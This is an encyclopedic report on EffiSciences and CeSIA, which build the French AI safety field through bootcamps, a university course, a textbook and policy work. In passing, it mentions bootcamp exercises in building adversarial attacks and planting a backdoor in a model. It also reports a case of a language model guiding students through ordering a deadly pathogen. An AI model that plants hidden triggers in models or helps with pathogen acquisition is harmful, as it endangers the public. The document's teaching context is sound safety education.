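# CeSIA and EffiSciences: Building the AI Safety Field in France

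## From a student initiative to a national center

EffiSciences is a French non-profit that began work in January 2022. Its members want to direct scientific research towards what they see as the century's most pressing problems, and they started with students at France's leading research universities. In 2024 its AI unit became the French Center for AI Safety, usually called CeSIA after its French name, Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA.

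AI safety means research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. The French name uses "sécurité" because it usually translates "safety", while "sûreté" translates "security". Both organisations focus mainly on general-purpose AI, the EU's legal term for models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models.

Much of their work, and nearly all of it before 2024, is field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field through teaching, events, funding and job placement. Field-builders do not do the research themselves, so they have to show the results of their work through what other people went on to do.

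### Why France mattered

In late 2023, the EffiSciences team posted a fundraising proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects ask donors for money. They wrote that France had some of the best researchers in the world, especially in mathematics and computer science, but had no AI safety pipeline until EffiSciences started to build one. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet (2023) added in *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit* that most of the country's top students had not yet learned about the most dangerous risks. Many of the students who knew about these risks wanted an internship in France but could not find one in AI safety.

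The students study at a few institutions. The École normale supérieure in Paris, also called ENS Ulm after its street, is a small and very selective school that trains researchers and academics. ENS Paris-Saclay is a separate school of the same type, south of the capital. It hosts a master's programme in mathematics, vision and learning (MVA, from its French initials), which Dana and colleagues call the most prestigious AI programme in France. Such claims come from people who teach there, but whatever the programme's exact rank, if a large share of future French AI researchers pass through it, a single course can reach them.

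By late 2024 the founders had a second, political reason. CeSIA pointed out in its launch announcement that Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and OpenAI all had research centres or offices in France. The French government had voiced strong reservations during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, favoured open-source development, and was about to host the international AI Action Summit in February 2025. In about two years, the organisation's focus moved from hiring teachers for neglected students to hiring people who could talk to the ministries of an influential and sceptical government.

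### How far "student group" fits

EffiSciences' co-founders include Siméon Campos, who later worked at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk, and Jérémy Andréoletti, a doctoral student in computational biology at ENS who also helped start an effective altruism group there. Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many of them consider advanced AI and engineered pandemics to be among the top priorities. Florent Berthet, who became EffiSciences' director, had previously co-founded and run EA France, the movement's national association. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie) headed EffiSciences' AI unit from 2022 to 2024.

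Outsiders tended to see EffiSciences as a campus club. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described it as "a university student group based in France" when recommending a grant of $9,600. In ai-phi's *Effective Altruism*, the host of a talk by an EffiSciences member called it an "ENS-led association". Both descriptions suit the group's origins and volunteers better than its staff, and from 2023 on, "a small paid team with students around it" is a fairer description. By June of that year, EffiSciences had 4 employees and about 20 volunteers. Its director had already run a national charity, and Segerie had finished the MVA in 2021 and then worked as chief technology officer of a start-up.

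The group named three topics: AI safety, biological risks and climate change. The AI unit was the most active. Diane Letourneur led the biorisk unit and taught a seminar at ENS on dangerous pathogens, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or serve as weapons. Climate is harder to trace, because Dana and colleagues mention it as a current focus in mid-2023, but the proposal on Manifund a few months later covers AI and biology and leaves it out. The group also worked on research policy. Andréoletti described a seminar on mission-driven research, meaning research organised around a social goal, and a report on the same theme with recommendations for French research bodies.

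### The ExTRA pipeline

In June 2023, Dana and colleagues published the AI unit's theory of change, an account of how the unit expected its activities to lead to the result it wanted. They called it ExTRA, for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment.

Exposure is a student's first serious contact with the subject, for instance at a talk or a hackathon. Technical upskilling teaches the programming and machine-learning skills that safety research requires. The main tool for this was the ML4Good bootcamps, residential courses of eight to ten days. Research means a first internship, a doctorate or a job. The chain ends with alignment, which usually means the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Dana and colleagues also counted concrete governance measures among the final steps.

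EffiSciences worked mostly on exposure and upskilling. Dana and colleagues reported that it was "quite difficult" to get trained students to take the last step into research, mostly because many could not find a first internship or programme. The existing international programmes were full. They advised other field-builders to concentrate on a very small number of exceptionally able or motivated people, since only such people would get through. They also planned to create openings themselves by offering internships at EffiSciences (which then had one research intern), awarding grants if money allowed, and possibly setting up an AI safety laboratory at a leading university in Paris.

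In its Manifund proposal, the team listed a likely cause of failure: EffiSciences might train people who then struggle to find internships or jobs. The programme could then produce many convinced and well-informed people but relatively few researchers, so a count of its alumni may not show how many went into research.

In their 2023 plan, Dana and colleagues intended to keep to research for the time being and hand the final steps over to other organisations, "especially in promoting concrete measures in AI governance". They also promised more resources for governance, with training days and recruitment at schools of political science. These two aims are consistent if EffiSciences meant to train people for governance and let others do the campaigning. Later that year, the team told donors that it hoped to influence the French policy arena, but "with extreme care".

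### A new organisation in 2024

According to CeSIA's launch announcement, its staff created the organisation in March 2024, but according to the fundraising page on Manifund, EffiSciences established it in May. March is the better date for the start of the work because it comes from the organisation's own later account. EffiSciences may have formally set up the project, or presented it to donors, in May. CeSIA initially operated under EffiSciences' legal structure. Berthet told a prospective donor on the Manifund page that this would continue until the team could register a separate non-profit, and a grant to CeSIA from the second half of 2024 also went through EffiSciences.

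The founding team came largely from the old one. Segerie became executive director, Berthet head of operations, and Manuel Bimich, who had been with the AI unit since its early days, head of strategy. Alexandre Variengien, whom the OECD lists as co-founder and head of research, had experience in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was the part-time scientific director.

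The team sought funding toward a twelve-month budget of $338,000, of which it had already raised $150,000. The budget allotted $212,000 to salaries for the equivalent of six full-time posts, $74,000 to programmes such as research grants and round tables, and $52,000 to offices, travel, computing and other general expenses. When CeSIA announced its launch, it had 8 employees, 3 freelancers and a group of volunteers. The announcement listed Variengien as a collaborator rather than a member of the core staff.

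ML4Good left at about the same time. CeSIA announced that a dedicated organisation would take over the bootcamps and expand them to ten a year. Its executive director would be Nia Gardner, who had helped organise a German edition in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) reflects the separation, naming ML4Good itself as the recipient of a January 2025 grant.

After giving up its largest unit, EffiSciences continued its work on biology. Its autumn 2024 syllabus, *Séminaire Biorisques*, lists eleven evening sessions at ENS Ulm on topics from antibiotic resistance to laboratory safety and bioterrorism. The course was open to students of every discipline and worth three credits. A doctoral student at the Institut Pasteur taught it, and students had to write a proposal of about four pages for a project to address a biological risk of their choice. In early 2025 the group prepared a five-day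 biosecurity bootcamp on the ML4Good model. According to Manifund's *biosecurity bootcamp by effisciences*, an application for EU money had failed, and EffiSciences contributed €5,000 of its own, enough for lodging, insurance and food. These preparations are the group's most recent clearly dated activity, and it is uncertain how active it still is in late 2026.

### From teaching to policy

On its 2024 Manifund fundraising page, the team wrote that public advocacy, which had not been a priority before, would now be a core activity alongside technical research and field-building. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked there why such a small and new organisation was attempting three very different things at once, and how worried its founders were about spreading themselves too thin.

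Berthet partly conceded the point, saying that the team might have to narrow its work but for the moment preferred to try several approaches and see which had the most effect. Berthet also said the activities supported one another, since teaching brought in volunteers, of whom there were more than fifteen, and technical projects helped CeSIA gain access to public institutions. The reply also showed that CeSIA was doing little advocacy at that stage. It was still recruiting someone for policy, and its public awareness work was done by one employee at roughly half time with three or four volunteers.

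CeSIA argued more fully in its launch announcement that technical research alone will not be enough, because any solution researchers find must still wait until policymakers and the public understand the problem. The 2023 plan had treated the supply of researchers as the main bottleneck. If political understanding is scarcer, briefing an official well does more than running another good bootcamp, and it no longer makes sense to leave advocacy to others. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about bottlenecks that CeSIA did not support with measurements. A summit was also coming to Paris and EU officials were drafting rules for general-purpose AI, which gave CeSIA further reason to take up advocacy.

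By early 2026 the narrowing that Berthet had foreseen had largely happened. Segerie describes a team of 7 with three tracks, which are French policy, the application of the EU's AI Act, and an international campaign for "red lines", prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Teaching is not among them, although Segerie still gives the university course and CeSIA still publishes its textbook. The headcount had hardly changed since the launch, so policy seems to have replaced other work more than it expanded the total.

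In spring 2026 CeSIA advertised three more posts and set a goal of building, over the next 18 months, the institutional capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. This includes defining risk thresholds in technical terms, evaluating models without relying on the companies' goodwill, and making disclosure a legal duty. In the advertisement, CeSIA compares the situation to banking before the 2008 crisis, when banks calibrated their own capital requirements, supervisors under a voluntary programme could inspect the books but not compel changes, and firms paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their products.

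### Who pays

At its launch, CeSIA listed its main funders without giving amounts: Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Longview Philanthropy; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; and "a recently established Swedish foundation" that it did not name. Ryan Kidd, who allocates money to projects through Manifund, paid for most of the textbook. EffiSciences had earlier received money from Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants. Most of the named funders belong to the effective altruism movement or work closely with it. The clearest exception is Erasmus+, the European Commission's education programme, which paid for some ML4Good bootcamps.

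The few sums that are public range from Open Philanthropy's $9,600 for EffiSciences to its January 2025 grant of £114,504 (about $140,000) to ML4Good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $48,000 for CeSIA from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. It lists another $20,000 for CeSIA in brackets. A footnote describes bracketed sums as extra money, but the bracketed sums in the list add up to far more than the $0.85 million of extra money that the fund reports, so the $20,000 was probably an advance on the $48,000. The $48,000 would cover only about a seventh of CeSIA's first planned budget.

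CeSIA named no AI developer among its funders, which gives it some distance from the companies it wants governments to regulate, but it still has ties to the industry. Besides Tallinn's investment, its advisers at launch included Fabien Roger of Anthropic, and its board included Milo Rignell of LightOn, a French AI company. Dependence on the donors' outlook is the larger issue. Open Philanthropy filed its EffiSciences grant under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks, and a group that depends on such grants has good reason to keep working on those risks. But Berthet and Andréoletti were active in effective altruism before or alongside their work at EffiSciences, so shared conviction explains the choice of topics at least as well as pressure from funders does. CeSIA also says that part of its funding was unrestricted, which lets the staff decide how to spend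 it.

Relying on one circle of donors is also financially risky. The FTX Future Fund, then a major source of effective altruist grants, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Reuters later reported that recipients might have to give money back, and that one was trying to return more than $150,000.

The founders publicly expressed more concern about their reputation than about their donors. They told funders on Manifund that French debate might split, as it had elsewhere, between AI safety and AI ethics, the older academic field that studies harms such as discrimination. Their remedy was to invite experts from both sides to the same round tables. That may reduce suspicion of the movement behind the money, but it does not identify the unnamed foundation or supply the missing amounts.

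## How the ML4Good bootcamps work

About twenty people attend each ML4Good bootcamp, staying in a rented house or small hotel for eight to ten days. They learn how modern AI systems work, discuss the risks and decide what they want to do about them. Teaching, food and accommodation are free. EffiSciences also tried hackathons, talks and study groups in its early days, but Dana and colleagues considered the bootcamp its most successful programme.

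### From application to last day

Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, described the selection process to Gergő Gaspar in an interview from the first half of 2025. A typical round drew 130 to 150 applications. The staff read all of them without AI tools, invited about 40 people to an interview and accepted 20 of them, or roughly one applicant in seven.

The interviews lasted about 15 minutes, enough for three or four questions. ML4Good had previously relied on the written form alone, but language models made it easy for applicants to fake motivation. Motivation is what the organisers most want to find, and they give a candidate's plans and intentions more weight than technical background. For the summer 2026 camps, ML4Good told applicants that bullet points were fine and that it would reject AI-written answers. Choosing people for their plans makes it harder to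 measure the camps' effect, because someone who already intends to work in AI safety might have done so without the camp.

Successful applicants agree to spend 10 to 20 hours preparing and to answer surveys after the camp. Before the September 2025 camp in Singapore, participants had to read the first three chapters of the AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA's free online textbook, according to one participant's *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*.

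The days are long. A software engineer who attended the UK camp in September 2024 described a typical day in *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report*. Work began at nine with two hours of lectures, usually one on a technical subject and one on a conceptual subject such as how AI could cause harm. Participants then practised the technical material, alone or in pairs, in notebooks that combine explanations with runnable code. After lunch they had another lecture and a workshop. From five until half past seven they discussed safety topics, asked the teaching assistants questions and gave feedback on the day. Sessions were voluntary, but nearly everyone attended all of them.

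The camp ends with a project that participants choose themselves. They had a day and a half for it in the UK in September 2024, and about ten hours over two days in Singapore. ML4Good promised two and a half days in a call for its European camps in 2025. In Singapore, some participants worked on governance or on ways of testing and controlling models, and two studied the inner workings of models that process speech. Many others set up systems to hold one another to plans such as applying for fellowships. Most researchers wouldn't call this a project, but it fits the organisers' aims for the last days.

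Career planning takes up much of the remaining time. In Singapore, each participant discussed a career plan with an assigned partner and got comments from the instructors. At the UK camp, participants set goals at the start, had one-to-one conversations about their careers and committed to specific actions afterwards. One of these was a writing group, which led to the software engineer's report.

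### The first curriculum

The early camps contained much more programming. Their model was MLAB, a three-week machine-learning bootcamp that Redwood Research, a Californian AI safety organisation, ran for people who wanted to work on alignment. EffiSciences told applicants for its summer 2023 camp that it had compressed MLAB's technical programme into ten days. It drew on AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course, for the material on risk.

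EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, an early call for applications in French, includes a day-by-day plan. It is undated, but a remark about the previous camp's location suggests it was for the second camp. Applicants needed strong motivation, a little coding experience and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics.

On the first full day, participants learned the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and used it to write an image-recognition network called ResNet. On the second day, they programmed the algorithms that adjust a network during training. Next, they made adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a model to make mistakes, and then planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

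Participants spent the third day building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, so building it meant working through each step between the input text and the predicted next word. They spent the fourth day experimenting with language models and the fifth morning on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), then had the afternoon free. The sixth day covered interpretability, with exercises on image and language models. On the seventh day, they read the safety literature and debated the merits of different research approaches. They spent the last two days on projects.

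Dana and colleagues reported that the technical sessions took about seven hours a day in the first part of the camp. In the evenings, the 16 to 20 trainees heard the two teachers' summaries of the reading course, talks on safety papers, and presentations by machine-learning researchers. They therefore heard the arguments about risk from early on, but only after a full day of programming.

The founders thought this training was useful even for people more interested in governance, because it gave them some understanding of the inner workings of the systems they hoped to regulate.

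### Why the founders kept it short

The founders chose ten days, half the length of MLAB, partly to save money. Dana and colleagues also believed that most of the benefit came from launching people into AI safety, and that teaching them a lot of machine learning mattered less. As they put it, "Kickstarting matters at least as much as upskilling". They wanted participants to realise they could be doing meaningful work within two years. If they were right, a longer bootcamp would cost more and put off people who cannot take the time, while adding little to the main benefit.

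Participants' accounts fit this view. *Reflections on ML4Good*, by a participant in the 2024 German camp, says that nobody could become even remotely competent in technical AI safety in ten days, but that the camp might set people on the way. To the participant's surprise, the most valuable part was the time for self-reflection in a motivating atmosphere. The participant in Singapore had been unsure about entering the field, and left convinced that it was possible to start without a master's degree or a doctorate.

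The founders also expected people to keep learning after the camp through study groups and hackathons, but this part of the plan worked less well. In November 2022, EffiSciences set up four groups of five students, most of whom had already attended a bootcamp. The groups that met remotely had trouble finding times and soon stopped, and some members gave up for lack of time and motivation. Dana and colleagues concluded that such groups need a weekly curriculum and regular mentoring.

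### From students to professionals

Over the next three years, the organisers changed how long the camps last, what they teach and whom they admit. The programme stayed at about ten days through 2024. The Singapore camp ran from 20 to 28 September 2025, and by 2026 the standard length was eight days.

Over time, the camps spent less time on programming and more on other subjects. For the first UK camp, ML4Good still planned seven days of deep learning, with some conceptual teaching, and three days on safety research. *Experience report ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, written by a participant, describes a broader programme in the UK in March 2024, covering technical topics, strategy and careers, and governance, including international agreements and control over computing power. At the German camp that year, technical material took up only about half the time. Participants still built GPT-2,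 but the technical lessons now came from ARENA, a much more technical training programme for people who want to do AI safety research. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good had added content to help participants make informed choices about their work, instead of only improving their technical skills.

The early participants were mostly students. By 2025 ML4Good was also recruiting people with work experience. Oliveira gave two reasons in the interview. ML4Good's board had come to expect advanced AI sooner, and wanted people who could contribute immediately, without going through several fellowships first. Professionals are also easier to place, because many of the jobs are outside academia. For spring 2026, ML4Good was "especially excited" about early- to late-career professionals who could soon contribute directly. This weakens the original French rationale for the camps, which was to reach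 top students before they chose a research topic.

The largest change was a separate course on governance, first held in France in July 2025. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* announced ten days of training, with no technical knowledge required. Oliveira expected about 40% of the curriculum to come from the technical course. The rest was to include the main approaches in the field, the history of the EU's AI Act and workshops on communicating with lawmakers and the public. Segerie, who had created the original curriculum, was due to teach.

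Some technically trained participants had already shown demand for this. One participant at the UK camp in March 2024 was finishing a two-year AI degree and had assumed that a technical background was of little use in governance. The workshops changed that view more than anything else at the camp, and the participant left with several ideas for contributing.

For 2026, ML4Good divided its camps into a technical track and a "governance and strategy" track, which also takes people interested in operations, media or field-building. Its spring and summer calls list six technical camps and four in governance and strategy. The summer technical camps were offered in the UK and France, and the two summer governance camps in France (ML4Good, 2026). Applicants for either track should already have taken a first step into AI safety, such as completing a course, attending a local group's events or reading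 widely. ML4Good no longer requires a year of university mathematics, but people completely new to AI safety are less likely to get in than they used to be.

### How a camp moves to another country

Participants in the first ML4Good camp, in France, formed Lausanne AI Alignment, a student group at the Swiss technical university EPFL. With help from EffiSciences, the group held the first camp abroad in February 2023. EffiSciences then helped Gardner and two other organisers with the German camp.

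Dana and colleagues said they could give a local group teachers, the programme, the coding notebooks and advice on logistics. They were looking for countries that already had people interested in AI safety but lacked the means to find the most promising ones. Local organisers did not have to write a course, which is probably the hardest part for a new group.

By spring 2025, ML4Good had also run camps in the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. It held a camp in Singapore in September, apparently its first in Asia, and scheduled camps in South Africa and Canada for 2026. Oliveira said ML4Good was running twelve camps in 2025, compared with the ten a year CeSIA had announced when it handed over the programme.

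Local partners remained important after ML4Good became a separate organisation. The course listing *Spring '26 bootcamps* describes the camps as partnerships with local organisations. The main coordinator of the Singapore camp was a member of the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The camp's 14 participants included people from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Taiwan, China and Japan. ML4Good asks people to apply for a camp in their own region, to reduce travel and help them build connections near home.

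Teaching is harder to delegate. Each camp has at least one teacher and two to four assistants. Oliveira thought that two experienced assistants could manage 20 participants but that two new ones would struggle. ML4Good therefore sometimes adds a second teacher who is learning to lead a camp, and it invites people who work in AI safety to take eight days away from their jobs to teach. It has only two full-time employees, with everyone else on contract, so it also has trouble running several camps at the same time.

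### What a camp costs

In 2023, Dana and colleagues put the cost at about €900 per participant, which they called far cheaper than MLAB. Two years later, Oliveira gave an average of about €30,000 per camp, with examples of a cheap camp and an expensive one. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Camp | Total cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early French camps | about €14,000–18,000 | 16–20 | about €900 |
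| Average camp, 2025 | about €30,000 | about 20 | about €1,500 |
| Cheap example, eight days | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Expensive example | about €40,000 | 26 | about €1,540 |

The most expensive camp was planned for 30 people. If all of them had come, its €40,000 cost would have been about €1,330 per person. Costs also depend on the country, since renting a venue is far more expensive in the UK than in Brazil or Colombia. The largest expense everywhere is staff, including teachers, assistants and sometimes a chef.

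The cost per participant rose by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, even though some camps had become shorter. Oliveira, however, told Gaspar that the early camps had probably cost more because each one had to be organised from scratch. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different things. EffiSciences used its own small team and volunteers as teachers, so the €900 may leave out much of the labour that ML4Good now pays for. Dana and colleagues did not give a breakdown, so the apparent increase is weak evidence that the camps became less efficient.

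Participants have come to pay more of their own travel costs. In its early French call, EffiSciences offered to cover transport so that money would not keep anyone away. By 2025, ML4Good had limited travel support to €180 per person, and in 2026 it expected participants to pay for their own travel unless they needed help.

Erasmus+ has paid for some of the bootcamps, but the amounts on public record are for Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy first supported individual camps through local groups. It recommended $21,092 for a ten-day camp in Lausanne, paid through an effective altruism group in Geneva. It recommended €53,000 for the 2024 German camp, according to *Effective Altruism Germany — ML4Good Bootcamp (2024)* (2024) by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

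The German grant is well above the €40,000 that Oliveira gave as the highest cost of a camp. It may have covered the organisers' wages or been more than the camp needed, but either way €30,000 may be too low an estimate of what donors give per camp.

By January 2025 Open Philanthropy was funding ML4Good itself. Its grant that month would pay for between four and five average camps. It later recommended a much larger sum, which Good Ventures lists as £709,496 over two years. That is roughly €400,000 a year, slightly more than the cost of twelve average camps, so one donor could cover nearly the whole programme. Oliveira, who spoke to Gaspar before the first governance camp, had no complaints about the availability of funds.

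### What participants liked and what they missed

Nearly all the participants who published accounts were enthusiastic, most of all about the other people. The UK group in March 2024 ranged from undergraduates to experienced postdoctoral researchers. Some had full-time jobs connected with effective altruism, and others had never heard of the movement. The participant who described the group thought this mixture made disagreement easier, and noticed that the teachers kept their own opinions out of discussions. *ML4Good Germany camp 2024* is similarly positive about a group that included entrepreneurs, philosophers and linguists as well as computer scientists.

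These accounts are useful for learning what happens at a camp but are a poor measure of satisfaction, because people who enjoyed a free course are more likely to write about it. Several participants wrote to help others decide whether to apply, and the Singapore participant received comments on the draft from people who had helped run the camp.

The complaints are more informative because they come from people who recommend the course. In March 2024 the programme ran from 9 am to 9 pm on most days, and the participant in the UK found the last sessions often became less productive. Six months later the organisers had shortened the day to end at 7:30 pm. The German participant wanted more technical content and fewer feedback forms.

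The software engineer at the second UK camp suspected that some lectures were too technical for part of the group and suggested running basic and advanced versions at the same time. The engineer also wanted the organisers to check in with people during the preparation and to include more practical programming in it. Mixed groups have good conversations but are hard to teach. Teachers can partly make up for this, as in March 2024, when they encouraged the participant with an AI degree to write critiques of papers while others learned the basics. The separate tracks of 2026 should also help, although knowledge will still vary within the technical track.

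The camp's breadth is another limitation. The software engineer estimated that someone already set on one field, such as interpretability, would spend 95% of the camp on other subjects. That person would do better with a specialised programme. The engineer recommended ML4Good mainly to people who were new to AI safety or had not yet chosen an area.

ML4Good's staff have been open about two further weaknesses. The first is that participants get little follow-up after the last day. Oliveira mentioned occasional meetups at conferences and updates by message, and said that the organisation concentrates on the camps. This is a serious gap because the course teaches relatively little and relies on people to continue by themselves, especially given that the 2022 study groups failed. The main substitute may be the arrangements participants make with each other in the final days, and whether those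 succeed depends on the individuals.

The second weakness is recruitment. Oliveira called marketing "a huge pain point" because ML4Good did not know how to find or address motivated people outside its existing circles. ML4Good may have reinforced the problem by publishing its recent calls on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and telling readers that referring strong candidates was among the most useful things they could do. Together with the preference for people who have already taken a first step, this favours applicants who know someone in the field.

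In September 2026 ML4Good and EquiStamp, a company that tests AI systems, tried a different approach, a five-day residential course in East Sussex for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. Hernandez (2026) explained in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* that the organisers had looked for people with little or no contact with AI safety events or effective altruism. Participants learned how developers train, test and safeguard advanced models, and applied this to decisions they already make at work, such as buying AI systems and judging suppliers' safety claims.

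## The university course, the textbook and the shorter events

The bootcamps attract people who are willing to spend a week or more on AI safety. EffiSciences also wanted to reach students who had never considered the subject, so in its first year it began teaching the Turing Seminar, a course that counted towards their degrees.

### How the course got into the universities

EffiSciences first taught the seminar to 40 students across ENS Ulm, ENS Paris-Saclay and the MVA master's programme. Dana and colleagues counted these as three universities, although ENS Paris-Saclay hosts the MVA.

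They made it sound easy to start a university course, advising that if a group had someone who could teach, it could be worth "sending a couple of emails" to ask. But EffiSciences had better contacts than most outside associations. Segerie, the main teacher, was a recent MVA graduate, and Andréoletti was at ENS. The group could also offer technical material that suited an AI master's programme, especially on interpretability, which Dana and colleagues thought the seminar had proved mature enough to teach.

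Because the course is accredited, students earn credit for it and can choose it over another option, instead of studying in their evenings. The organisers get a regular audience and the university's implicit approval. AI ethics already had that approval in France, which made it easier for professors to teach it and find support for their research. Dana and colleagues wanted the same for the most scientifically grounded work in AI safety, so that young researchers would not have to choose between the field and an academic career.

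The group also contributed to courses run by others. It helped researchers set a final exam on AI safety in their existing courses, and Segerie evaluated students' technical safety projects in the MVA's course on responsible machine learning. This takes less work than running a course, and a professor remains in charge.

### What the Turing Seminar teaches

The original course had ten two-hour sessions, for which Segerie wrote about a thousand slides. It was adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that EffiSciences also used at its bootcamps. The first sessions covered what the best AI systems could do. Students then studied threat models, or accounts of how such systems could cause serious harm, and the course ended with interpretability in image models and transformers.

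Salle and Segerie, who taught the ENS Ulm version, planned a textbook on the same material, and their list of topics fills in the middle of the course:

- Reward misspecification: developers train a system towards a measure that does not capture what they want.
- Goal misgeneralisation: a system performs well in training but has learned a different goal, which becomes visible only in new situations.
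- Scalable oversight: people try to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to check directly.
- Governance: the rules and institutions that control how companies develop and use AI.

Dana and colleagues found that even an academic course needed a lot of interaction. They recommended ten-minute discussions between students in some sessions, and exercises at the end of each part of a lesson.

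The course later shrank from 20 hours of class time to 14. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* describes one edition, apparently from 2024–25, as seven two-hour sessions plus a project, which gave students more to do on their own. According to its *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor*, EffiSciences looked for outside mentors for projects from its bootcamps and university seminars. They would meet groups of one to three students for an hour or two a week over about three months, so a group could get about as many hours of supervision as of lectures.

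The content has also moved towards policy and testing. ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay now base their teaching on the AI Safety Atlas, the textbook that grew out of the course. The Atlas has a full chapter on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluations were not among the topics Salle and Segerie listed in 2023. The chapter on governance comes before all the technical ones.

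Enrolment has grown since the first year. In a 2024 proposal on Manifund, the textbook team reported that 100 machine-learning master's students had enrolled the year before. In mid-2025 CeSIA still put the figure at about 100 a year across the two schools. The increase from 40 may be smaller than it looks, because the 40 were students who attended, not everyone who enrolled.

### Was it the first of its kind?

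When it launched in 2024, CeSIA called the seminar the only accredited university course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI and suggested, with a question mark, that it was also the first in continental Europe. Later descriptions dropped the question mark. In early 2025 the textbook team credited Segerie with "Europe's first general purpose AI safety course", and AI-Phi later introduced Segerie as the creator of the first university-accredited course of this type in the EU.

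The claim is plausible but unproven. Confirming it would require a search of European course catalogues from before 2022, and CeSIA has not cited such a search. The German examples are too recent to refute it. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* offers 20 places to students, who work in pairs on topics such as robustness and interpretability. The University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes a weekly seminar on making AI safe, ethical and beneficial.

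Whether the seminar is still the only one in France depends on what "AI safety" includes. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, in *Beyond Prompting*, use the term for present-day problems such as invented facts, bias and attacks through malicious prompts. Under that definition, France has several courses:

- École Polytechnique has a 36-hour computer science course called "Systèmes Intelligents Sûrs" (safe intelligent systems).
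- IRT SystemX's *Trusted AI Advanced Master’s Degree* covers robustness, bias detection, testing and technical standards.
- ENSTA Paris has a graded course on risk, law and "meaningful human control", with autonomous weapons among its case studies.
- Poibeau (2025), in *PSL Master in Artificial Intelligence & Society*, describes a two-year degree that combines machine learning with ethics, law and governance.

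The ENSTA course description still refers to "the future AI Act", so it probably dates from before the Act passed in 2024. French students could therefore earn credit for studying the risks of AI when CeSIA called its own course the only one. Unlike the Turing Seminar, though, these courses do not focus on severe harm from general-purpose models. Within the MVA itself, established academics now teach a related course, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which covers ways to make neural networks less opaque.

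### The AI Safety Atlas

In 2023 Salle and Segerie published a draft textbook section on interpretability, their first attempt at writing teaching material, and asked readers for corrections. Markov Grey, who had written scripts for educational videos on AI safety, became the main author and the only person working on the textbook full time. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, also contributed, and Corruble and Roger advised.

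The Atlas was meant to replace the reading lists used by most AI safety courses, which sent students to blog posts and papers that assumed different background knowledge, used different words for the same idea and linked to still more reading. In the groups Grey had attended, about half the participants had left by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original ten or twelve were attending regularly at the end. The Atlas was therefore planned to have a one-page summary of each chapter and a one-paragraph summary of each section, with proofs and code in appendices. It has an open-source licence, and most chapters have a guide for discussion leaders. One person who helped lead the Turing Seminar wrote on Manifund that this guide "did most of the heavy-lifting".

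*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) begins with four general chapters on capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. It sorts risks into misuse by people, misalignment (systems that fail in ways nobody intended) and systemic risks, which arise when AI interacts with markets, institutions and other complex systems. The strategies chapter groups remedies by the same categories. Five technical chapters follow, on evaluations, specification, generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. Grey, Segerie and colleagues had also planned a chapter on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, but by 2025 they were offering to write it only if donors funded their most expensive plan.

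The Atlas's closest competitor is *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook with an accompanying online course from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Atlas team says that book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in a single subsection, while the Atlas goes much deeper into specific technical problems and proposed solutions. This depth makes the Atlas more useful to someone preparing for research, but also means it will go out of date sooner.

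The textbook's own 2025 funding request, *AI Safety Atlas* on Manifund, called this a big risk. Its answer was to use AI tools to search papers, blog posts and podcast transcripts, which the writers had tried on the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. Readers gave the newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. The writers had also become more experienced, so the tools may not explain the difference.

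Most outside comments on the funding page were brief and enthusiastic. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning a machine-learning bootcamp, was more critical. Acelas recommended a talk based on the risks chapter but thought it made two results in biology sound more alarming than they were. In one, a language model had guided students through ordering a deadly pathogen, but its plans contained errors that would have caused the plans to fail. In the other, teams had ordered the Spanish flu virus, but a leading expert had told them how to get past the suppliers' checks.

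There is some evidence that researchers also use Grey and Segerie's work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites the literature review of safety evaluation methods that they published in May 2025.

Ryan Kidd's first grant covered only the minimum budget, because Kidd expected the authors to find other donors. Open Philanthropy did contribute, though Kidd had thought this unlikely. In 2025 the team asked for at least €47,000, to fund one full-time post and basic updates for six months, and up to €183,000, to fund a year of work with new chapters, videos and professional translations.

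### How many students use the Atlas

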